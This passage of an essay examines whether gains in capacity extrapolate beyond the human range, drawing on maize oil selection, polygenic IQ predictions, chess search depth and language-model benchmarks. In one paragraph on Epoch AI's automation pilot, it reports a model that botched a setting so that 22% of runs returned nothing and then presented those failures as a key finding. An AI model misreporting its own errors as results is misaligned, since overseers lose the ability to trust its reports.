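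We can look for problems that are negligible in people but grow with a mind's capacity. For example, working memory loses its contents after about 15 to 20 seconds without rehearsal. If rehearsing an item takes half a second, a person can rehearse four items in two seconds. A mind holding forty items would need twenty seconds, and might lose the first before getting back to it. So if it depends on rehearsal as people do, it may be able to keep only about forty items unless its builder also makes rehearsal faster or memories last longer.

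Another check is to count the variables that the most demanding step of a task requires. If it requires five, we should expect little further benefit beyond about k = 5, however steep the line is among students. If it requires ten, we should expect almost no benefit within the human range and perhaps a large one above it.

Human data might show some warnings of such a change. If attention were about to replace storage as the bottleneck, then among the students with the largest memories, reasoning should depend less on k and more on attention. Researchers would have to compare slopes rather than correlations, because the narrow range of k among these students would weaken the correlation even if nothing had changed. In the mutualism model, differences between people also grow as M approaches the value at which growth never stops. With 16 processes, raising every K by 1 raises each final level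 by 4 when M is .05 and by 100 when M is .066. Researchers could see this warning only if they could observe minds with different values of M.

A builder could also test the parts separately. Woodward calls a system modular if someone could in principle change one part without changing how the others behave. If memory is modular, researchers could measure how storage, rehearsal and attention each respond to a heavier load, then combine the results to predict the whole system's behavior. If enlarging storage changes how attention works, that prediction will fail, and the builder will have to test larger memories a few items at a time. Plant breeders face a simpler version of this problem when they try to predict the oil content of maize from its components.

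## A test from a century of plant breeding

In SDs, breeders have moved the oil content of maize almost as far from its starting point as k = 40 is from the average student. They also recorded forecasts along the way, so we can check how well people predicted results beyond the original range. The experiment began at the University of Illinois in 1896, and by 2005 the breeders had completed 106 generations of selection for high oil. According to *Maize selection passes the century mark*, it is the longest continuous genetics experiment in higher plants.

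### Four strains from one variety

C. G. Hopkins bred four strains from a single variety, Burr's White, selecting one each for high oil, low oil, high protein and low protein in the kernel. Each year the breeders analysed 60 to 120 ears from each strain and kept about one in five for seed. In the high-oil strain, for example, they kept the ears with the most oil.

*Recurrent Selection for Transgene Activity Levels in Maize Results in Proxy Selection* reports that the original kernels averaged 4.7% oil, with a range of 4% to 6%. After 61 generations, the high-oil and low-oil strains differed by about 14 percentage points, according to Dudley (2007) in *From Means to QTL*. That difference was 34 times the original phenotypic standard error, which here means the SD among individual ears. The two protein strains differed by 19 times the original standard error.

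The original SD of oil was therefore about 0.41 percentage points. The high-oil strain, at 14.8% oil, was about 24 SD above the original average, and the low-oil strain was about 10 SD below it. By generation 100 the high-oil strain had reached 22.4%, or about 43 SD, compared with 49 SD for k = 40.

### Twelve forecasts from trend lines

Leng (1961), in *Predicted and Actual Responses During Long-Term Selection for Chemical Composition in Maize*, compared the results with forecasts that earlier researchers had made by extending trend lines. Edward East made four after 10 generations, F. L. Winter four after 28, and C. M. Woodworth and colleagues four after 50. The table gives each forecast and what had happened by the next evaluation:

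| Strain | After 10 generations | After 28 generations | After 50 generations |
|---|---|---|---|
| High oil | Level off soon (wrong) | Keep rising (right) | Rise 1.8 points in ten generations (rose 0.5) |
| Low oil | Level off soon (wrong) | Near its limit (doubtful) | No change (fell 0.2 points) |
| High protein | Level off soon (wrong) | Keep rising (wrong) | No change (rose 3.3 points) |
| Low protein | Level off soon (right) | No change (wrong) | Fall 0.7 points (fell 0.2) |

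Two of the 12 forecasts held, and a third may have. Woodworth and colleagues thought the low-oil strain had reached its limit, as forecast, but its oil content had fallen from about 1.4% to 1.0% between generations 30 and 50.

East had seen rapid gains slow and inferred that they would soon stop. But the high-oil strain gained more after generation 10 than before it. The low-protein strain hardly changed for about twenty generations, then its protein content began to fall steadily.

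Protein content in the high-protein strain rose for nearly forty generations and then stopped rising, so Woodworth and colleagues expected no further change. Three generations after their forecast, the breeders began adding nitrogen fertiliser. Protein contains nitrogen, and Dudley suggests that the extra supply let plants with genes for higher protein show their advantage. The rate of gain rose from 0.14 to 0.26 points per generation. The soil probably caused at least part of the plateau, but nobody could have distinguished a limit of the soil from a limit of the strain by fitting a curve to the first fifty generations.

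Straight lines did better over the long run in one strain. Woodworth's line for high oil, extended to generation 100, predicts 23.3%, close to the actual 22.4%. A line based on only the first nine generations predicts 26.7%, which overstates the gain by about a quarter. This is the best evidence in the experiment for extending a line far beyond the original range. But the low-oil strain changed almost as fast in those first nine generations, and its line predicts a negative amount of oil after about generation 22.

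### The breeder's formula

Breeders also have a formula for the expected gain per generation:

R = i × σ × h²

The selection intensity, i, is how many SDs the chosen parents are above the average of their strain. If breeders keep the best fifth, i is 1.4. σ is the trait's SD, and h² is its heritability, the share of the parents' advantage that passes to their offspring. If oil content has an SD of 0.41 points and a heritability of 0.5, the formula predicts a gain of 1.4 × 0.41 × 0.5, or about 0.29 points.

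Leng applied the formula to each strain at the start of each of the six decades. He estimated heritability by dividing the gain per generation in the previous decade by the parents' advantage. For the first decade, he used the first two or three generations instead. Of the 24 forecasts, 5 were reasonably accurate (3 of them for high oil), 14 were too high and 5 were too low.

Strictly, the formula predicts only one generation ahead, because selection can change both the SD and the heritability, as it did here. Dudley reports that in both oil strains the heritability estimated from actual gains fell from 0.50 in the first nine generations to 0.08 after generation 59. The high-oil strain still gained 0.16 points per generation in that later period, compared with 0.22 at the start, because its ears had come to differ much more from one another. This increase in variation partly offset the fall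 in heritability and kept the strain's line nearly straight.

### Predicting oil from its components

Most of the oil in a maize kernel is in the germ, the part that grows into a new plant. Leng therefore split oil content into components:

oil in kernel = germ's share of the kernel × oil content of the germ + oil elsewhere

He had measurements of these components from generations 6 and 40. In the high-oil strain, the germ had grown from 14.0% to 21.5% of the kernel, and its oil content had risen from 42% to 47%. Extending both trends to generation 60 gave a germ that made up 26% of the kernel and was 50% oil. Adding 1.9% for oil elsewhere, he got

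0.26 × 50 + 1.9 = 14.9%

In the low-oil strain the germ had hardly shrunk, but its oil content had halved, from 30% to 15%. Here are the predictions for generation 60:

| Method | High oil | Low oil |
|---|---|---|
| Breeder's formula | 17.2% | 1.20% |
| Components | 14.9% | 0.65% |
| Straight line through total oil at generations 6 and 40 | 15.2% | 0.30% |
| Observed | 14.8% | 0.77% |

Leng concluded that useful forecasts of such complex traits require a sound biological analysis of the trait. He did not calculate the straight line in the table, which uses the same two generations as the components. For high oil, the line does nearly as well as the components, so much of the components' advantage over the formula in that strain may come from using a trend over 34 generations instead of ten. For low oil, the components do improve the forecast.

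The component method also had an easier test than the earlier forecasts. Leng applied it after he knew the results, and to only two strains, because he had no similar way to divide up protein. The prediction for high oil also depended on his choice to keep the oil outside the germ at 1.9%, although it had risen from about 0.5% since generation 6. If he had extended that trend too, the prediction would have been about 15.7%.

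Leng's forecasts for the years after 1961 were a fairer test. He expected the low-oil strain to need at least another 10 to 20 years to reach its limit, because maize embryos can't survive with much less than 4% to 5% oil in the germ. Dudley reports no progress in either low strain after generation 76, which the low-oil strain reached about 15 years later. Leng expected the high-oil strain to gain about one percentage point every ten generations and reach 18.8% oil by generation 100. It reached 22.4%, and Woodworth's simple line came closer. Leng's figure was deliberately cautious, since he had assumed that only the germ's size would keep increasing. Still, knowing the components helped more with predicting the low-oil strain's limit than the high-oil strain's rate of gain.

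Even the rate of gain may be specific to one breeding programme. A separate Chinese population went from 4.71% to 15.55% oil in 18 cycles of selection, according to *Genetic dissection of QTLs for oil content in four maize DH populations*. The Illinois strain took about sixty generations to reach nearly the same level.

### What happened to the other traits

The forecasts so far predict a trait from its own past. The students' line predicts reasoning from another trait, k. The maize experiment can also test that kind of prediction, because the breeders measured protein in the oil strains and oil in the protein strains.

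If protein rose in a straight line with oil, selecting for high oil should have raised protein and selecting for low oil should have lowered it. Dudley reports that over the first seventy generations protein rose in both oil strains, from 10.9% to about 15%. Oil stayed the same when the breeders selected for high protein and fell from 4.7% to 3.1% when they selected for low protein. No single straight line fits either pair of results. Chance may explain some of this, since the strains were small and highly inbred, but a line through the original ears would have been a poor guide to the trait they weren't selecting for.

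As its oil content rose, the high-oil strain lost starch, which fell from 43.5% to 33.6% of the kernel between generations 65 and 100. The shares of a kernel's components add up to 100%, so when oil and protein take up more, something else must take up less. Dudley concludes that breeders will find it hard to raise either oil or protein without losing starch.

### An IQ above 1,000

Hsu (2014), in *On the genetic architecture of intelligence and other quantitative traits*, cites the maize experiment in support of a much larger prediction about people. It uses an additive genetic model, in which each DNA variant raises or lowers a trait by a fixed amount, whatever other variants a person has. Nautilus' *Super-Intelligent Humans Are Coming* gives a popular version of the calculation:

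1. About 10,000 variants affect intelligence, each by a small amount.
2. The number of favourable variants differs between people with an SD of about √10,000, or 100. So 100 extra favourable variants raise IQ by one SD, or 15 points.
3. Someone with the favourable version of all 10,000 would be about 10,000 ÷ 100, or 100 SD, above average.
4. That is 1,500 points above the average of 100, so the person's IQ would be well over 1,000.

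Hsu acknowledges that IQ may have no meaning at this level, as we would expect of a score that ranks people against each other. He is still confident that such a person would be far more able than anyone who has ever lived.

The figure of 100 SD depends on how many favourable variants people already have. Let N be the number of variants and p the share for which the average person has the favourable version. That person lacks N(1 − p) favourable variants, and the SD is √(Np(1 − p)). Dividing the first by the second gives the distance from the average to the best possible genome:

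distance in SDs = √(N(1 − p) ÷ p)

With N = 10,000, this gives:

| Favourable variants the average person has | Distance to the best genome | IQ |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 100 SD | 1,600 |
| 90% | 33 SD | 600 |
| 99% | 10 SD | 250 |

Hsu's data suggest that most variants are uncommon and harmful, and his example is an average person with 9,000 favourable variants and 1,000 unfavourable ones. With those numbers, the best genome is about 33 SD above average, a third of the headline figure. The number 10,000 is also uncertain. Hsu estimated it by counting how many more DNA differences there were between people who differed more in ability. He found about 40 more differences per SD of ability, but the random error was 50 to 100.

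A larger uncertainty is whether the effects keep adding up. Hsu gives good reasons to think they do within the human range. Relatives resemble each other in IQ roughly in proportion to the genes they share, and additive models predict milk yield well in dairy cattle. He also explains why such models can work even when genes interact. If two variants each occur in 10% of people and are inherited independently, only 1% of people have both, so any special effect of the combination hardly shows up in the data.

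But this explanation also weakens the extrapolation. If interactions can be strong and still barely affect differences between people, a good additive fit among people is weak evidence that the model holds for a genome in which a thousand variants have changed at once. In Hsu's illustration, people within 3 SD of the average have between 900 and 1,100 unfavourable variants, and the prediction is for someone with none. Removing the first hundred might help a lot and the last hundred very little, for instance if the variants are faults in a system whose performance has an upper limit.

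The maize results do support part of Hsu's argument. Oil content, like intelligence in his model, depends on many genes with small effects. *Quantitative Genetics in the Genomics Era* reports that at least 50 regions of DNA contributed to the difference between the high-oil and low-oil strains, with none contributing more than 2%. Selection combined favourable variants that had been scattered among the original plants, producing a strain with far more oil than any of them. Human DNA therefore plausibly contains enough variation to produce people more intelligent than anyone so far.

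The experiment is weaker evidence that the effects add up. Crosses between the high-oil and low-oil strains contained less oil than the average of their parents, but they should have matched it if the effects were additive. Dudley thinks interactions between genes may have helped selection continue for so long, because a variant with no effect in the original plants could become useful once other genes had changed. If so, adding up the effects measured in Burr's White would have given the wrong forecast, though perhaps one that was too low.

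### The 2025 dispute over edited embryos

In 2025 the founders of a gene-editing start-up made a smaller prediction. Using existing studies of DNA and test scores, they estimated that 500 edits to an embryo would raise its future IQ by about 50 points, while choosing the best of 500 unedited embryos would raise it by only about 12. They later corrected some errors and put the gain from 500 edits at about 85 points. They recommended staying close to the natural human range at first, but thought much larger gains would eventually be possible, since breeders have made chickens about 40 SD heavier than their wild ancestors.

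A statistician objected that about 95% of people have IQs between 70 and 130, so the data can't show whether the model still works at 185. If IQs follow a normal curve, only about 60 living people would score that high. To show how much the choice of model matters, he compared two simple ones. In one, each favourable variant adds a point of IQ, and in the other it multiplies IQ by 1.01:

| Favourable variants added to a person with an IQ of 100 | Adding | Multiplying |
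|---|---|---|
| 1 | 101 | 101 |
| 5 | 105 | 105.1 |
| 500 | 600 | about 14,500 |

Few people have many more of these variants than average, so data from living people would hardly distinguish the two models.

Under the multiplying model, the additive estimate is too low, but the critic also described how it could be too high. Suppose that 100 variants each raise the level of a brain chemical that most people have too little of. The average person has 7 of them, the best number is 15, and nobody has more. In the data, each extra variant helps, but an embryo edited to have 50 would have far too much of the chemical.

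He also guessed that about two thirds of the variants were correlated with higher scores without causing them. He added that studies tend to overestimate small effects, and that the prediction adds up hundreds of them. The founders had allowed for some of the resulting error, but they and the critic disagreed about how much remained.

One of the founders replied that additive effects do seem to hold for at least one extreme person. The former basketball player Shawn Bradley is 2.29 metres tall, 8.6 SD above the average American man, and has no known medical condition that would explain his height. *Common DNA Variants Accurately Rank an Individual of Extreme Height* (Sexton, Ebbert and colleagues, 2018) added up the estimated effects of 2,910 of his variants. His score was 4.2 SD above average and higher than all 1,020 scores in the comparison group.

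This is weak evidence for the additive model. The score correctly ranked Bradley first, but it predicted that he would be only about 1 centimetre taller than average, and he is 52 centimetres taller. Among 407 people in the comparison group whose heights were known, the correlation between score and height was .06, too small to distinguish from chance. So we can't tell from Bradley's case whether the effects of all his genes were additive. The founder agreed that this one case was not enough evidence.

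A larger study provides a better test, though its subjects were much closer to average height. *Common Variants Show Predicted Polygenic Effects on Height* examined 1,214 people from the tallest and shortest 1.5% of a population of about 78,000. The additive scores of the tall people were as high as expected, but those of the shortest people were not as low as expected, so something else must have made some of them short. The tallest 1.5% begins about 2.2 SD above average, while an IQ of 185 is 5.7 SD above and Hsu's best genome is 33 to 100 SD above.

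The critic seems right that these data can't confirm a gain of 85 points, and the model is even less reliable for Hsu's prediction. It would be much safer to use the model to predict the effect of a few edits that keep a person well within the human range, provided the variants cause the difference.

### Small steps and a single leap

The high-oil strain gained about 43 SD in 100 generations, or less than half an SD per generation. The equivalent for k would be about a third of an item. At each step the breeders measured the new ears and discarded about four fifths of them. They didn't need to know in advance which combinations of genes would work, because plants that failed to grow for any reason left no seed.

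Someone who edits hundreds of variants at once, or builds a mind with forty places in one step, doesn't have this protection. If two changes interact badly, or one part of the system can't keep up with another, there is no intermediate version in which to notice the problem while it is small. It would also be unethical to repeat the breeders' method with children, by making many and continuing only with the most successful.

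The breeders' goal was also simpler. They needed kernels that contained a lot of oil and still grew into plants that produced seed, so a kernel could lose nearly a quarter of its starch and count as a success. Someone building a mind wants it to reason well, which depends on many parts working together, so a comparable loss in attention or learning could cancel out the gain from a larger memory.

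A system that changes gradually can still enter a new regime, as the low strains did when they reached their limits. But people who enlarge a system a little at a time can notice when the gains stop. The Illinois breeders could continue for a century, even though most of their forecasts were wrong, because they chose each generation's parents by measuring the ears they had grown.

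## Cases where machines passed the human range

The Illinois breeders took a century to move oil content by 43 SD. Engineers have moved several mental parameters much farther by building machines. In some of these cases, we can compare what a line fitted to differences between humans would have predicted with what the machine could do.

### Digit span and arithmetic

Digit span is the number of random digits a person can repeat in order after hearing them once. Ilić and Gignac, in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, cite a 2015 paper by Gignac and Weiss. According to its title, digit span has a mostly linear relation to general intelligence, and "every extra bit of span counts". The same paper found that arithmetic was the best single indicator of general intelligence among the subtests in the Wechsler test for adults.

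Suppose adults repeat seven digits on average, with an SD of 1.3, and digit span correlates at .5 with general ability. A home computer from 1982 with 64 kilobytes of memory could hold about 65,000 digits. That is 50,000 SD above the human average, so the regression line predicts general ability 25,000 SD above average. For arithmetic, suppose people do 20 simple additions a minute, with an SD of 5, and the correlation is again .5. If the same computer does 1,000 additions a second, the line predicts general ability 6,000 SD above average.

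The two predictions differ by a factor of four, and both are wrong about the machine, which couldn't reason about anything until someone wrote a program for it. People who add in their heads have to concentrate, remember partial results and keep track of where they are, and these skills also help with other problems. Ilić and Gignac mention studies in which several separate abilities each predicted how good people were at arithmetic. A computer adds with a circuit that needs none of those abilities, so we can't infer anything about them from its speed.

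The home computer arguably never tested the students' line, because the prediction for k = 40 concerns a mind with everything people have and more places in memory, whereas the computer had the places and almost nothing else. But then the prediction depends on the rest of the mind, and we can't learn from the slope of 0.32 SD per item which other parts are needed.

### Programs that take IQ tests

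In 2003 Pritika Sanghi and David Dowe described a program of fewer than a thousand lines that scored close to the human average on several published IQ tests. It recognised common types of question, such as number series, and applied simple rules for each type. The program could only answer test questions, whereas a person with the same score could also learn to drive or follow the plot of a film.

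Machines' digit span went far beyond the human range, but their reasoning didn't improve with it. Sanghi and Dowe's program achieved a test score in the human range but lacked the broader ability that such a score indicates in people.

The psychologist Douglas Detterman proposed a stricter test in 2011, after IBM's Watson had beaten two champions of the quiz show *Jeopardy!*. Experts on human intelligence would write a new set of IQ tests for the machine. At the first level, its makers could then supply data and algorithms for the tests. At the second, the machine would have to organise the information itself, using only the algorithms it already had. Sanghi and Dowe's program belongs at the first level, because they wrote its rules knowing the question types.

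Ilić and Gignac suggest that language models have to some extent met the second standard, since developers know not to train a model on the tests used to evaluate it. They leave open whether high scores show intelligence or only achievement, meaning skill gained by practising similar material. Chilson and Schwitzgebel note that language models already score above the human average on IQ tests, but deny that this establishes human-level general intelligence.

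### Search depth in chess

A chess program looks ahead by trying sequences of its own moves and the opponent's replies, up to some number of half-moves (one move by one side). It then scores the resulting positions with a formula, the evaluation function, and picks the move that leads to the best position it can force. Good human players look further ahead than beginners, but the differences among strong players are small, so they would provide little basis for extrapolating the effect of depth. Programs can play each other at different depths, however, which lets researchers measure directly how much extra depth improves play.

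Junghanns, Schaeffer and colleagues (1997), in *Diminishing Returns for Additional Search in Chess*, report that a program searching one half-move deeper than its opponent scored about 80% of the points in a match. In several earlier chess experiments, the gain from extra depth had stayed steady at every depth tested, whereas in Othello and checkers it shrank as depth increased.

Chess ratings make it easy to see what a steady gain would imply. A player rated D points above an opponent should score

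score = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^(−D/400))

so a score of 80% corresponds to 241 points. If every half-move were worth 241 points, a program searching 30 half-moves would be about 5,060 points stronger than one searching 9. The weaker program would then score about one point in every 4.5 trillion games, and even a single draw in a million games would be far too many.

Junghanns and colleagues found that chess does have diminishing returns. Programs searching up to nine half-moves made so many errors that the effect was hidden. A simple model shows how this can happen. Suppose that each extra half-move removes 30% of a program's serious errors, that errors occur at random, and that whichever side makes fewer of them wins:

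| Errors per game, shallower program | Errors per game, deeper program | Score of the deeper program | Gain in rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 9.8 | 80% | 245 |
| 9.8 | 6.9 | 76% | 205 |
| 2 | 1.4 | 62% | 85 |
| 0.2 | 0.14 | 53% | 20 |

In this model, each extra half-move removes the same share of the remaining errors, but it adds fewer wins as depth increases because fewer errors remain. The first two rows would be hard to tell apart in a 100-game match, where chance alone moves the score by about four percentage points. Someone who had tested only weak programs would see a seemingly constant gain and might assume it continued at any depth.

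The returns to deeper search also depend on the rest of the program. Guid and Bratko (2007) had three programs, Crafty, Rybka and Shredder, analyse more than 40,000 positions from grandmasters' games to increasing depths. The pattern of diminishing returns varied with the quality of the program's evaluation function and with how good the position was for one side. To some extent it also varied with the phase of the game and the number of pieces left. The value of an extra half-move of search measured in one program may therefore not hold for another that searches equally deep.

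Whether returns diminish also depends on whether we measure search by depth or by the number of positions examined. A typical position has about 35 legal moves, and even a program that skips unpromising lines very efficiently has to examine about six times as many positions for each extra half-move. If each half-move added the same gain, so would each sixfold increase in positions, which is a logarithmic curve. The 1990s results looked like a straight line when plotted against depth, but they would already have shown strongly diminishing returns if plotted against positions.

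Chess is still the best of these cases for expecting large gains beyond the human range. Programs kept improving long after they searched more positions than any person could, and they now beat every human player. More search helped because programmers had built the whole program around it. The program evaluated each new position with the same function and could always use the result to choose a move.

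### Longer inputs to language models

Language models can take in far more text at once than a person can keep in mind, whether or not we call that working memory. If a model used every part of its context window equally well, a short problem should be as easy to solve in the middle of a long text as it is alone.

Du, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, tested this by padding the same problems to different lengths. They put each problem's facts at the start of the input and its question at the end, and filled the gap with essays or blank spaces. The problems were school arithmetic, multiple-choice questions, programming, and sums of three variables from a list of fifty. In a separate check, they asked the models to recite the facts and the question word for word, and counted any difference as a failure.

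When its input was padded to about 30,000 tokens, the small model Llama 3.1 8B could still recite 970 of 1,000 multiple-choice problems perfectly, as many as without padding, but its accuracy in answering them fell by 24.2%. On sums, its accuracy was 96% without padding. At about 7,000 tokens, that accuracy had dropped by 59%, while its recitation score had dropped by only 8%.

The larger commercial models did better. These are their scores without padding and with 30,000 blank spaces between the facts and the question:

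| Model | School arithmetic | Multiple choice | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 87.8% → 80.8% | 82.4% → 81.4% | 68.3% → 65.2% |
| Claude 3.5 | 95.3% → 89.3% | 82.2% → 14.6% | 90.2% → 85.4% |
| Gemini | 83.2% → 89.4% | 81.9% → 78.0% | 86.0% → 84.2% |

Most of the losses are a few percentage points, and Gemini got better at arithmetic. Claude's collapse on multiple-choice questions probably has a separate cause. Random guessing among four options would score 25%, so a score of 14.6% suggests that the model often failed to give an answer in the expected form. (Du and colleagues' figures for Claude on the variable sums are identical to those for programming, which looks like a copying error.)

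Distraction can't explain all of the losses. Du and colleagues found a similar drop when they prevented the models from attending to the padding, so that only the distance between the facts and the question had changed. Performance also fell when they put the facts right before the question. They recommend asking a model to recite the relevant facts and then solve the problem from this short recitation, which raised GPT-4o's score on a long-text benchmark by up to 4%.

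The students who remembered more also tended to reason better. But as the input grew longer, Llama's recitation hardly changed while its problem solving got much worse. So a test of how much a machine can reproduce may greatly overstate how much it can reason with, and someone who measured k = 40 in a new kind of mind would have to check for the same gap.

The experiment is a limited test of extra capacity because it varied how much text a model had to handle, not the size of its window. To measure the effect of a larger window, researchers would have to compare copies of one model that differed only in window size. The models are also old, and two of the five were small. The commercial models' results give some reason to think that better models lose less.

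### Do abilities go together in models?

If abilities correlate across AI systems as they do across people, a very high score on one test would suggest high scores on others.

Ilić and Gignac looked for this pattern in language models listed in March 2024 on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models. They started with 3,862 models and kept 591 after removing apparent near-copies. Each had scores on 12 tests of commonsense reasoning, mathematics, reading and specialist knowledge. All the correlations between the tests were positive, averaging .73, compared with .45 to .50 in people. A single general factor accounted for 65.6% of the variance in the models' scores, compared with 40% to 50% in people.

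The best single indicator of the general factor was a set of questions on algebra, statistics and econometrics. This is close to the human pattern, in which arithmetic is a strong indicator, and very unlike the home computer. Ilić and Gignac suggest that the better training and design a language model needs to do multi-step mathematics well also help it with other tasks. Language models presumably differ from the home computer because they have to learn arithmetic with the same network they use for everything else.

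The higher correlations don't necessarily mean that abilities are more unified in models than in people. Several of the tests had hundreds or thousands of questions, which leaves little noise to weaken the correlations, though the six shortest tests still correlated at .63. The tests also covered a narrow range of abilities, since all were verbal or mathematical and none required spatial reasoning. That probably isn't the whole explanation either, because even the verbal parts of the Wechsler tests correlate at only .55 to .60 in people.

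Another possible reason is that models differ from each other more than people do. If one general ability lies behind all the tests, the correlation between two tests is the share of their variance that this ability explains. In people that is about .47, leaving .53 for everything else. If general ability varied 1.75 times as widely and nothing else changed, its part would grow to .47 × 1.75², or 1.44, and the correlation would be

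1.44 ÷ (1.44 + 0.53) = .73

A somewhat wider spread of ability would be enough to produce this figure for the models, which varied very widely in size, from about 100 million weights (the numbers that training adjusts) to 238 billion.

Size could also account for much of the general factor. A developer with more money can afford more weights and more training text, which tend to make a model better at everything. Test scores would then correlate across models even if the abilities had no influence on each other, just as concentration could make memory and reasoning correlate in students. Ilić and Gignac found that the number of weights correlated with the general factor at .54, but they didn't have enough information about training data to find out how much of the remaining variation it would explain.

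The 591 models are also not 591 independent cases, because many public models are modified versions of the same few originals. Ilić and Gignac tried three ways of removing near-copies and got very similar results, but the strictest compared the models' names and sizes, so it could miss models with quite different names that were built from the same original.

We can also use their data to test whether a line holds beyond the range it was fitted to. They left out two unusually large models when they calculated the correlation between size and general ability. The other 577 models had an average of 14.2 billion weights, with an SD of 18.9 billion. The largest model had 238 billion, which is 11.9 SD above average, so a line with a slope of .54 predicts general ability 6.4 SD above average. Typical scores on these tests were about 49%, with an SD of 20 percentage points, so the line predicts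 that the model would answer roughly 150% of the questions correctly, which is impossible.

The relation between number of weights and ability had started to bend well before that. Ability rose steeply up to about 10 billion weights, stayed about level between 10 and 20 billion, and rose slowly from 30 to 80 billion. Scores on a separate factor for knowledge and reading stopped improving at 15 to 20 billion. Ilić and Gignac explain this with a 2022 result by Hoffmann and colleagues, who found that developers make the best use of more computing power by increasing the weights and the training text in equal proportion. Many of the larger models may have had too little text for their size. In that case the bend reflects how developers built these models, and a developer who increased both together would see a different curve.

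An experiment by Google supports the idea that increasing a model's size improves its performance. Google trained versions of its model PaLM 2 with between 3.9 and 16.1 billion weights and gave them 27 tests. Larger versions did better, though the gains were not linear on every test.

### The same index score, different work

A single score can leave out large differences between newer models. Epoch AI, a research group, combines many benchmarks into an index of general capability. It also gives models tasks from its own work and grades the results by the standards it applies to employees. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of six models met the employee standard. Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra were roughly tied at the top of the index, but GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% on the work tasks, 17 percentage points below Fable 5.2.

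We might expect such a gap to be impossible if models had a strong general factor, but Ilić and Gignac's figures suggest otherwise. Their general factor left 34.4% of the variance in a typical test unexplained. With an SD of 20 points, two models with exactly the same general ability would differ on one test by typically

20 × √(2 × 0.344) ≈ 17 points

This agreement with Epoch's gap is partly luck, since the models and tests were different. Epoch also averaged over several tasks, 11 of them in an earlier round (Mantell and Stewart 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). If the differences between two models were unrelated from task to task, averaging over 11 tasks would shrink the typical gap from 17 points to 5. A gap of 17 in the average therefore suggests that Epoch's tasks share some demand that the index misses.

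Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, found that models did better at clearly defined tasks, such as coding and data analysis, than at open-ended ones that required judgment. In one pilot, GPT-6 Astra set the limit on answer length so low that 22% of runs returned no answer, then presented these failures as a key finding about the models it was testing. Benchmarks mostly use tasks that are easy to grade, so they would rarely catch a mistake like this.

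In that round, GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1 both scored 65%. Hong and colleagues warn that this doesn't mean the models were 65% of the way to doing the job, because the points they earned may have been the easy ones. An employer would have rejected or revised every piece of that work. But Fable 5.1 had become good enough at making basic charts that Epoch dropped the task from the test and partly automated it.

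Scores on the index also differ by subject. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that GPT-6 Astra scored 166 overall, 170 in mathematics and 164 in software engineering, while Fable 5.1 scored 164 overall and 167 in software engineering. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) likewise rank GPT-6.2 Astra first across 206 tasks from eleven fields but consider it bad at software engineering. These differences are small compared with the distance between any of these models and the ones Ilić and Gignac studied. The index separates weak models from strong ones, but it is much less useful for predicting which of two strong models will do a particular job better.

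### Strange intelligence

Chilson and Schwitzgebel think we should expect profiles like these. They argue against the linear model of intelligence, which ranks all minds, at least roughly, on one scale from narrow AI through human level to superintelligence. They consider any such scale arbitrary because there are a great many possible goals and environments, and no correct way to list or weight them. If one reasonable formula gives a system an intelligence of 3.56, another equally reasonable formula will give it a very different score.

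Chilson and Schwitzgebel call human intelligence "familiar" and expect AI to be "strange", meaning it will combine superhuman abilities with errors that almost no person would make. Their main example is image recognition. Researchers can change a picture in ways that nobody can see and make a program misidentify the object in it. In 2019 Andrew Ilyas and colleagues showed that the programs were responding consistently to real features of the images that people don't notice, which counts against critics who have taken the errors as proof that the programs understand nothing. Chilson and Schwitzgebel compare the errors to optical illusions, which fool people without showing that people lack general intelligence.

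On this view, one strange failure doesn't show that a system is unintelligent, just as a high puzzle score wouldn't show that a mind with k = 40 was generally capable.

The best reply is that the choice of weights hardly matters when abilities correlate strongly. Suppose that two researchers disagree about what intelligence is, and that each averages six tests, with no test in common. If every pair of the 12 tests correlates at r, the two averages correlate at

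6r ÷ (1 + 5r)

| Correlation between single tests | Correlation between the two averages |
|---|---|
| .73 (Ilić and Gignac's models) | .94 |
| .47 (people) | .84 |
| .10 | .40 |

The two researchers would rank the language models of 2024 in almost the same order, so calling their scales arbitrary would be misleading. Chilson and Schwitzgebel leave room for this reply, because they say a single scale loses a huge amount of information to the extent that correlations between abilities are weak. So the dispute is largely about how strongly abilities correlate among the minds we want to compare.

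The reply works for a group of similar systems that differ widely in overall level. It works less well for the strongest models, which are so close overall that their order can depend on which tests we choose. It fails for a mixed group of calculators, chess programs, language models and people, because a calculator leads in arithmetic but can't do most other things at all. We don't know which group a mind with k = 40 would resemble. The human correlations might be a reasonable guide to its other abilities if it were a person with an unusual genome, but they might not apply at all if an engineer built it on different principles.

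A defender of the linear model also doesn't need weights if one system is better than another at every task, because every formula that counts success as a good thing will rank that system higher. Chilson and Schwitzgebel think AI is unlikely to surpass people at every task as long as the two work differently. This prediction about future systems could be wrong even if they are right that intelligence has many dimensions.

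### How much five cases can tell us

Machines have gone far beyond people or earlier machines in digit span, arithmetic speed, search depth, input length and number of weights. Increasing one of these helped when engineers had built the rest of the system to use it, as in chess, or expanded other things along with it, as when developers give a larger model more text. It did little for reasoning when the rest of the machine could not use it. The benefit did not keep growing linearly over the whole range machines covered for any of the five.

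Even if these five parameters were a random sample, five failures out of five would be consistent, at the usual 95% level, with the line holding for as many as 45% of all parameters, because 0.55⁵ is about .05. But they aren't a random sample. All five come from digital computers, two of them from language models, and people may remember digit span and arithmetic because the failures are so absurd.

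None of these cases involved enlarging a single parameter in a mind that otherwise worked like ours. Chess comes closest, since the two programs in a match could be identical except for search depth. Researchers could run a similar experiment by training versions of a language model that differ only in how many earlier facts they can use at each step. They could then test each version on problems that require combining three, six or twelve facts at once, to see whether extra capacity keeps helping or stops helping once the model can use as many facts as the problem needs.
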